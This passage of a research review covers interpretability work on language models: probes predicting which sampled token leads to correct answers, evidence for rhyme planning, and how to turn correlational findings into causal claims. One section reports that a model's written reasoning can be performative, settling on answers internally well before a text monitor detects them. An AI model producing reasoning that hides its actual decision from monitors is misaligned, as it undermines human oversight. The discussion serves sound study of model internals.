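The 58.7% for MLP outputs is the best result from 224 settings, because Yang and colleagues tried eight probe sizes at each of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers. With 729 pairs from 199 prefixes, the standard error of a pairwise AUC is probably between 2 and 3.5 points, so the best of 224 useless probes could easily score several points above 50%. The controls, which used shuffled labels or randomly chosen entries of the activation vector, scored about 50%, but Yang and colleagues ran them only on four settings that had already done well. A stricter control would shuffle the labels and then repeat the whole search.

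A second dataset gives a better test, using the same problems but positions where the model was less uncertain. Yang and colleagues kept the vector entries they had selected on the first dataset and refitted only the weights. The setting with four entries at layer 9 fell from 58.7% to 47.6%. A setting with two entries at layer 17 scored 57.3%, but the model's log probabilities reached 54.9% on this dataset without any training.

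The results for two larger models are more encouraging. The best probes scored 62.0% on Qwen3-8B and 62.3% on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while probes given only the token's identity scored 55.1% and 52.6%. These scores are also the best of many settings. All three models probably contain a real signal, but it is weak, and its location in the smallest model is uncertain.

### Letting the probe choose

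If the probe ranks candidates well, following its ranking should lead to more correct answers. Yang and colleagues trained a probe with four entries at layer 17 on 400 of the problems and tested on the other 100. Qwen3-1.7B first wrote 4,000 tokens normally. Over the next 4,000 tokens, they used one of several rules to pick the next token at up to 64 uncertain positions. The model then completed each text 128 times.

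| How the token was picked | Correct answers | Gain over ordinary sampling (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50.21% | | |
| Most probable candidate | 50.56% | +0.35 | −3.47 to +4.18 |
| Candidate picked at random | 51.84% | +1.63 | −2.03 to +5.30 |
| Probe's top candidate | 54.51% | +4.30 | +0.60 to +8.28 |

Random picking is the fairest comparison because it intervenes in the same way without the probe's information. Picking with the probe scored 2.67 points higher, with an interval from −0.75 to +6.22, so the experiment doesn't establish that the probe's ranking caused the gain. With a limit of 8 interventions, the probe did slightly worse than random picking, and with 16 they were about equal.

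Some details favour a real effect. The gain over ordinary sampling grew with the number of interventions, from 0.60 points at 8 through 2.08 and 3.66 to 4.30 at 64. It was also 4.70 points on the 61 test problems that were not used to choose the probe's settings. But two runs of ordinary sampling that differed only in their random draws scored 46.98% and 53.44%, so a larger test is needed to confirm a gain of this size.

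### Before the model reads the token

The probes so far used the activation at the candidate token. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that needs only the branching position. They took the vector $x$ there and multiplied it, entry by entry, by the candidate's column $u_t$ of the unembedding matrix. In the last layer, and ignoring layer normalisation, the sum of these products is simply the candidate's logit. A probe on the same products gives each of them a weight of its own:

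$$z_t = \sum_d x_d\, u_{t,d} \qquad\qquad s_t = \sum_d w_d\, x_d\, u_{t,d}$$

The model's output thus uses one fixed combination of the products, and the probe can learn another. With 256 of the products, such a probe reached a pairwise AUC of 59.2%, about the same as the best one on candidate activations. (It is also the best of many settings.)

If the result holds up, the model's activations contain this information before it processes a candidate. Since all the candidates share $x$, the information may be less about where a particular token will lead than about what kind of token would help at this point in the solution. Processing the token seems to add little that a linear probe can use.

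### Early signs of a wrong answer

In the study of looped models, which run their layers several times per token, Kirin used the first 48 tokens of each answer to a logic question and kept only answers that hadn't yet stated a conclusion. To rule out differences in question difficulty, Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. A probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%).

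A later check on a larger set of 237 pairs suggests that the probe mostly recognised texts that would soon commit to an answer, which on these questions were usually wrong. In 185 of the pairs, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion first, and the probe was right 76% of the time. In the other 52, it was right 52% of the time, which is about chance. The probe may have contained little information about whether the reasoning was sound.

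The signal was also visible in the text. A simple classifier using the prompt's words and the same 48 tokens was right on 75% of the 73 pairs. The probe was right on only 53% of the pairs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on 57% with a related looped model, neither clearly different from chance. Yang and colleagues have no comparable check, because their text baseline uses only the candidate token. A separate model that reads the prefix and the token together might predict a candidate's value just as well.

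Predicting failure doesn't necessarily help prevent it. Kirin tried steering along the probe's direction and giving more loops to questions the probe marked as hard, among other things, but none of it improved the answers. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had the same problem in *What Am I Missing?* with a different kind of candidate. They paused a model in the middle of a maths solution and had it write a question to a "teacher", which was usually the same model. Before the teacher replied, a probe used the activations from before and after the question to predict how often the final answer would be correct. Using both activations worked better than using either alone, so the sampled question added information to what the prefix already contained.

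The average squared error of these predictions (the Brier score) was 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for one with 14 billion. These scores are hard to judge without knowing the share of correct answers, because if 80% are correct, predicting 80% every time scores 0.16. When Luo and colleagues used the probe to decide when the model should ask for help, the interventions made correct solutions wrong as often as they corrected wrong ones.

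### Planning a word before writing it

These probes predict whether an answer will be correct. Research on planning looks more specifically for a representation of a particular later word that affects the words before it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. The model's representation of a future word must cause it to produce that word later, and must also cause it to write a context that leads up to the word. Decoding the word in advance isn't enough to show planning. If a model always continues the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict many of its future tokens, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them.

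The simplest test uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely continuation is "an accountant", while a rival such as "a bookkeeper" starts with a different article, so the right article depends on a noun the model has not yet written. Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest Qwen3 models always produced "a". On a similar task, some of the smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog" because they had computed the number but had not used it to pick the verb.

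At the final "is", Hanna and Ameisen found sparse features that represent the planned word, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. The features had almost no effect when "a" was correct, perhaps because "a" is the model's default. They might have raised the logit of "an" directly, without any planning, so the researchers repeated the test with all other features held fixed. The effects became much weaker, so the features work partly through others, including some that promote the article.

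This is good evidence that a prefix activation can represent a later part of a candidate and influence which candidate the model chooses, but in this case the planned word is only one word ahead.

### Rhymes

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic provide the best-known evidence for planning over a longer distance in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They built an attribution graph, which shows the features that contributed to an output and how those features affected one another. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline after the first line.

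Every possible second line branches from the newline, so these features were active before the model had written any of that line. They also represented two rival endings at once, so the activation contained candidate rhymes rather than a settled decision.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from another poem. They tried the change at several positions, and it affected the last word only at the newline. The features also influenced the words between the newline and the last word. In the original line, the "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit".

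In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers added either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. One of the successes they list ends with "hare", so they may have counted near-synonyms. This shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can usually end a line with a word researchers insert, but it is weaker evidence about how often the model plans by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

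### Does it happen in other models?

Other researchers have found information about the coming rhyme at the newline more often than they have found models using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme word a model would write about eight tokens after the newline. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes at the newline did clearly better than probes at the first token of the new line. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

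The researchers then replaced the newline's activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the next line used the other couplet's rhyme in up to 63% of samples (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer, although the probes had found the rhyme in the newline's activation. These models kept using the last word of the first line directly. Replacing that word's activation at any layer changed the rhyme.

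Even the result for Gemma doesn't show that the model had planned a particular word. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so the newline may have carried only the sound to match. Hanna and Ameisen similarly found that Qwen3 models often identify a rhyme in advance but rarely write the line to lead up to a chosen word. *What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting that steering changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. But steering adds a direction from outside, so, like Anthropic's injections, it shows what a model can do with a plan and doesn't establish whether the model had one without the intervention.

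Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated Anthropic's intervention on four small open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for another rhyme word worked almost only at the last token before the rhyme. The effect was strong enough to change the text in only two of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. When the feature was added at the newline, its word usually became the first word of the new line, and the rhyme did not change.

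Jacopin had found the features by the words they promote, which could have missed features that represent a plan. A further test therefore replaced the newline's entire residual stream, at every layer, with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin thinks this limits Anthropic's finding but doesn't refute it. That seems right, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably far larger than these models, and the newline can influence the rhyme in at least one open model, Gemma-3-27B.

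## Do these measurements give the reasons for the model's output?

Suppose a program samples "tea" after the snow prefix, although "coffee" was twice as likely. Someone who asks for the reason could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

| What "reason" could mean | In the example | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What raised the probability | The word "snow" raised the logit of " tea" | Attribution, ablation and patching at prefix positions |
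| What settled the random draw | The random number fell in the range for " tea" | The sampler's settings and random numbers |
| What information was available | The vector at the final "of" carried the fact that it was snowing | Probes |
| What would justify the choice | A hot drink suits cold weather | Facts about the task |

### The random draw

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe sampling as a lookup on a line from 0 to 1. Suppose " coffee" covers 0 to 0.24 and " tea" covers 0.24 to 0.36. A random number of 0.30 then gives " tea". With the same tokens, weights and numerical conditions, the model computes the same probabilities every time, so only the random number, and no activation, can explain why one run gives " tea" and another gives " coffee".

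The sampler's temperature also affects the probabilities. It divides every logit before the softmax, so at a temperature of 0.5, coffee would be four times as likely as tea instead of twice as likely.

A researcher can still ask whether this particular run would have produced "tea" if the prefix had been different. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) adds random noise to each logit, chooses the token with the highest total, and reuses the same noise when the probabilities change. Suppose the noise was 0.2 for coffee and 1.5 for tea, giving totals of 14.200 and 14.807. Tea would still be ahead after an edit that raised coffee's logit by 0.5, but not after one that raised it by 1.0. If nobody saved the noise, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to sample noise consistent with the text the model produced.

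The answer depends partly on the sampler. Suppose the lookup number is 0.25, which gives "tea". An edit then raises the probability of "coffee" from 0.24 to 0.26 and of "tea" from 0.12 to 0.14. The same lookup number now gives "coffee", even though the probability of "tea" rose by a larger proportion. A sampler that adds noise instead would keep "tea", because with the same noise an edit can't switch the output to a token whose probability fell relative to the original token's.

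### Information and justification

For the model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions, a conclusion's validity could be a reason in some of the other senses but not all of them. When a conclusion was valid, YES was justified, a probe could usually detect the validity, and the validity raised the logit difference. But validity didn't decide the answer, because the model would have answered YES anyway. Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that their probes are correlational and that they didn't test the threshold by changing activations.

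Activations alone can't show that a choice was justified. Showing that requires an external check, such as a proof, a database or the share of completions that reach the right answer.

### Why candidate activations come too late

Many of the measurements in earlier sections use activations at the candidate's own tokens. A simple argument limits what these can explain:

1. The model computes the probabilities at the branching position from the prefix alone.
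2. The sampler picks the first token from those probabilities, using its settings and a random number.
3. The model computes a candidate's activations only once the candidate's first token is in the input.
4. A value that doesn't exist yet can't affect a choice.

So a candidate's activations did not cause the choice of its first token.

In teacher forcing, the hardware may process all positions at once, so "later" refers to position in the text, not to time. The conclusion still holds, because attention at "of" can't use the vector at " coffee". A researcher could replace that vector with any other, and the probability of " coffee" would stay at 0.24.

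Candidate activations can still be evidence about the cause. If "snow" raised the probability of " coffee" and also detectably changed the vector at " coffee", finding that change is a good reason to look for its source in the prefix. But "snow" would then have caused both effects, and the change in the vector would not be what raised the probability.

There are three replies worth considering.

**The prefix may already hold a plan.** The experiments on rhymes suggest that it sometimes does. But a plan at the newline or at "of" is a prefix activation, so this possibility is consistent with the argument about where to look. A successful probe is also not enough to show that a plan affected the output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that decodable information about the future may be mere anticipation, or may be there because it helps with the current prediction. For example,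 a probe at "of" might predict "chocolate" two tokens ahead only because it detects "snow". A plan for "chocolate" helped cause " hot" only if weakening the plan makes " hot" less likely.

In a long candidate, early activations cause later tokens, so the conclusion applies only to the first token. For example, the vector at " hot" helps give " chocolate" its probability of 0.90. In a 20-token candidate, 19 of the 20 terms in the log probability can depend on the candidate's own activations.

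Each activation can affect only the tokens after it, but pooling combines activations from all positions. To explain why " apple" followed " hot" in "hot apple cider", a researcher can use the vector at " hot". The mean over all three tokens also includes the vectors at " apple" and " cider", which could not have affected the choice of " apple". It would be better to explain each token separately, using the activations before it.

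Some systems score every candidate before selecting one, and in these systems candidate activations do cause the selection. When Yang and colleagues let a probe pick the next token, the pick depended on four numbers from the MLP output at each candidate. Those numbers fully explain why the program ranked one candidate above another, but they don't explain the probabilities that the model had already given the candidates. This distinction matters when someone describes such a system as "the model choosing".

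### Information the model doesn't use

A probe shows that information is available, but the model may not use it. The vector at "of" probably encodes that the customer is "she". If changing "she" to "he" left coffee's lead at 0.693, the information would be present but would not affect this comparison.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found this in small models trained on brackets. Probes could decode the depth of the nesting, a distance within it and the bracket at the top of the stack. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the attention connection that carried the top of the stack made performance collapse. (These are different interventions, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.)

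A model can use information about the correct value and still output the wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on final-layer activations from trials where the model had output the wrong value. In one setting, the probe identified the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected from guessing. The paper cites this as support for the view that the value was "present but not used". But the information may have raised the correct value's logit and left it in second place, in which case the model used the information and something else outweighed it.

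*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses a small example to show that logits can reveal information that doesn't change the model's top answer. A label is 0 or 1. The logit for answer 0 is always 0, and the logit for answer 1 is −2 if the label is 0 and −1 if the label is 1, so the second logit reveals the label exactly. Greedy decoding picks answer 0 whatever the label is, but random sampling picks answer 1 12% of the time when the label is 0 and 27% of the time when it is 1. Whether the label affects the output therefore depends on how the program picks the token. The paper adds that even if a probe predicted a label better than the logits did, this wouldn't show that the information missing from the logits caused a failure.

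A failed probe doesn't prove that the activations have no effect on the output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf (2026) of function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when researchers add them to its activations. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output even though two kinds of vocabulary projection and a two-layer probe all failed to decode the answer.

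### Coffee instead of what?

The reason for a choice also changes with the rejected candidate. Suppose the "snowy weather" feature raised the log probability of "hot chocolate" by 0.8, "coffee" by 0.5 and "tea" by 0.2, and lowered that of "water" by 0.7. (The numbers are made up.)

| Why coffee instead of ... | Contribution of the snow feature |
|---|---|
| water? | +1.2 |
| tea? | +0.3 |
| hot chocolate? | −0.3 |

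In the same run, the feature is a strong reason for coffee over water, a weak reason for coffee over tea, and a reason for hot chocolate over coffee.

Leaving out the rejected candidate doesn't remove the comparison. The gradient of a log probability is

$$\nabla \log P(\text{coffee}) = \nabla z_{\text{coffee}} - \sum_{v} P(v)\,\nabla z_v$$

so it compares coffee with the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Cho and colleagues subtract the plain average logit, in which " gravel" counts as much as " tea". For greedy decoding, the runner-up is a sensible choice of rival, because it would have won if coffee had lost enough ground. For other questions it seems best to report several rivals.

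### Candidates the model would never write

A researcher who needs a rejected candidate can write one, such as "an infusion of leaves". If the model gave " an" and " infusion" a probability of 0.001 each and the last two tokens 0.5 each, it would sample the phrase about once in four million attempts. The vector at " leaves" would then come from a state the model almost never reaches on its own. A probe that separates this phrase from "coffee" may only detect that the text is odd.

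This is one more reason to prefer on-policy candidates, though only the activations and score terms after the first unusual token are suspect.

Interventions carry a similar risk. A large edit can put the model in a state that no text would produce, and its output in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

### Several explanations for one output

Suppose two features each add 0.4 to coffee's lead over tea and everything else subtracts 0.107, giving the usual total of 0.693. Either feature alone is enough to keep coffee ahead, by 0.293. One researcher could report the first feature as the explanation and another could report the second, and both explanations would pass a test of sufficiency.

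*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many such cases in a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true). Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for the same problem in pre-trained language models from three families by testing every subset of a reported group of neurons. Alternative sufficient groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is a problem for work on rival continuations because researchers often pick prefixes where the model is unsure.

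The study also found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with values from other inputs.

Multiple explanations matter less if they describe the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that different circuits were interchangeable in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits it obtained by varying the analysis in defensible ways were not interchangeable. For now, a claim that one feature set is *the* explanation should be supported by a search for others.

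### An error signal that didn't fix errors

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a signal that predicts wrong answers also causes them. They had models solve maths problems step by step, recorded the activation at the last token of each solution, and trained a linear probe on 100 problems to predict whether the answer was wrong.

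On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.72 for P(True) and 0.68 for the solution's log probability. A probe on the first step alone reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used that step's word counts. The interval for the first-step probe is wide (0.63 to 0.84). The word-count classifier is also weak, so the text may contain more of the signal than its score suggests.

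They then tried four ways of using the signal. They subtracted the probe's direction during generation, picked the answer with the lowest error score, had the model revise its answers, and patched activations from correct solutions into new attempts at the same problem. The table shows accuracy:

| Intervention | Comparison | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the error direction, moderate strength (5) | No steering | 53% → 56% | 60% → 60% |
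| The same, highest strength (8) | No steering | 53% → 47% | 60% → 64% |
| Probe's pick from 12 answers | Random pick | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Revising every answer | First answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Patching, equal blend of both states | No patch | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |
| Patching test, subtracting the error direction (0.5) | No patch | 65% → 65% | 33% → 47% |

Majority voting among the 12 answers reached 75% in both models. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

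The main probe reads an activation at the last token of a finished solution, which is too late to have caused the answer in that solution. The signal at the first step is more interesting because it could have affected later steps.

The experiments don't show that it had no effect. Picking answers and asking for revisions don't change the signal at all, so they test whether it is useful, not whether it is causal. The blended states ruined the output, which shows that the edit did damage but not what the error signal was doing. And the last row contradicts the claim that every intervention failed, since accuracy in the 7B model rose by 14 points. (The percentages fit a test of only 15 problems, where this would be two extra correct answers, so it may well be chance.)

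Much of the probe's performance may also come from differences between problems. A signal that mostly reflects a problem's difficulty wouldn't help much in choosing between answers to that problem. On 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for correct ones. For the 14B model, the averages were 0.50 and 0.45. The text gives effect sizes of 0.55 to 0.83 for this comparison, but the table gives 0.13 to 0.69.

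*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patched single activations from a step-by-step solution into a run where the model had to answer directly. On average, 17% of the activations recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Most patches failed, but the successes suggest that Yuan and colleagues' failure to find a reliable way to reduce errors through this signal may be partly due to their edit.

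### Written reasons and internal evidence

Asking the model why it wrote "coffee" is simpler, but its reply is a new continuation, generated after "coffee" is already in the text. Because the model can attend to earlier positions, the reply could reflect the computation that happened there. It could also be a plausible justification that the model would give for any drink.

Reasoning written before the answer avoids the timing problem, because its tokens can affect the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how closely this reasoning tracks the activations. They gave multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), cut the reasoning off at many points, and predicted the final answer at each point in three ways. A probe with learned attention weights used the activations up to that point. In forced answering, the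 model had to answer immediately. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the model had settled on.

On MMLU, where most questions need only recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. To measure this, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means that they kept pace:

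| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In one MMLU example about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90% probability to DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

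Part of the gap arises because the monitor had to report whether the text had reached an answer, and an honest solution may state its answer only at the end. Forced answering is better evidence that the remaining text was unnecessary, because the model could already give the same answer without it. But the prompt is unusual, and Boppana and colleagues suggest that this may have lowered the accuracy of forced answering in the smaller models.

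Some of the written reasoning was genuine. On MMLU, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. It was less clear whether written changes came before or after internal ones. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a jump in the probe's prediction as at other times. In GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come first. Both patterns varied with the size of the time window or the jump, so these results don't establish whether the text reports an internal change or produces it.

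### From a correlation to a cause

Suppose a researcher suspects that the model gave "coffee" a higher probability than "tea" because of the snow. To turn that suspicion into a causal claim, the researcher could run the following checks in order, starting with those that take the least work. The results are made up.

1. **Fix the choice.** The researcher specifies the prefix, the two candidates, the score and the decoding rule. Here the score is the logit difference at the final "of", 0.693 in favour of coffee, and the program decodes greedily.
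2. **Check the timing.** The suspected cause has to be at or before the branching position. A "winter drink" feature at " coffee" fails. A "snowy weather" feature at " snow" passes.
3. **Check that the feature detects snow.** It should respond to snow in other sentences, including ones without the word "snow", and stay quiet in sentences about other weather. Otherwise the researcher has found a cause but given it the wrong name.
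4. **Estimate its effect on both candidates.** Attribution gives 0.5 for coffee and 0.2 for tea, so setting the feature to its average should lower coffee's lead by 0.3, to about 0.39.
5. **Remove it from the same prompt.** With the average value, the lead falls to 0.41. Values from other prompts give 0.36, and zero gives 0.44. If these had disagreed about the direction of the effect, the claim would stop here.
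6. **Compare with random edits.** Changes of the same size in random directions at " snow" move the lead by at most 0.04, and the model still writes fluent text after the real edit. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation.
7. **Add it to another prompt.** The fog prompt favours tea by 1.2. Adding the snow feature at " fog" reduces that to 0.9, as predicted. Steering alone would show only this much, that the feature *can* favour coffee. Step 5 shows that it did so in the original run.
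8. **Look for substitutes.** The researcher records whether later components make up for the removal, then searches again with the feature switched off. If a second feature also carries the snow, the claim should cover both.
9. **Predict new cases.** Before running them, the researcher predicts the effect on 50 new sentences about snow and drinks. If the lead falls as expected in most of them, the claim extends beyond this one prompt.

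Dupre la Tour and Mossing did steps 4 and 7 for their "provocative" feature, so step 5 would be the natural next experiment.

If the snow feature passes every check, it raised the odds of coffee over tea from about 1.5:1 to 2:1. With greedy decoding, the model would have written "coffee" even without the feature.
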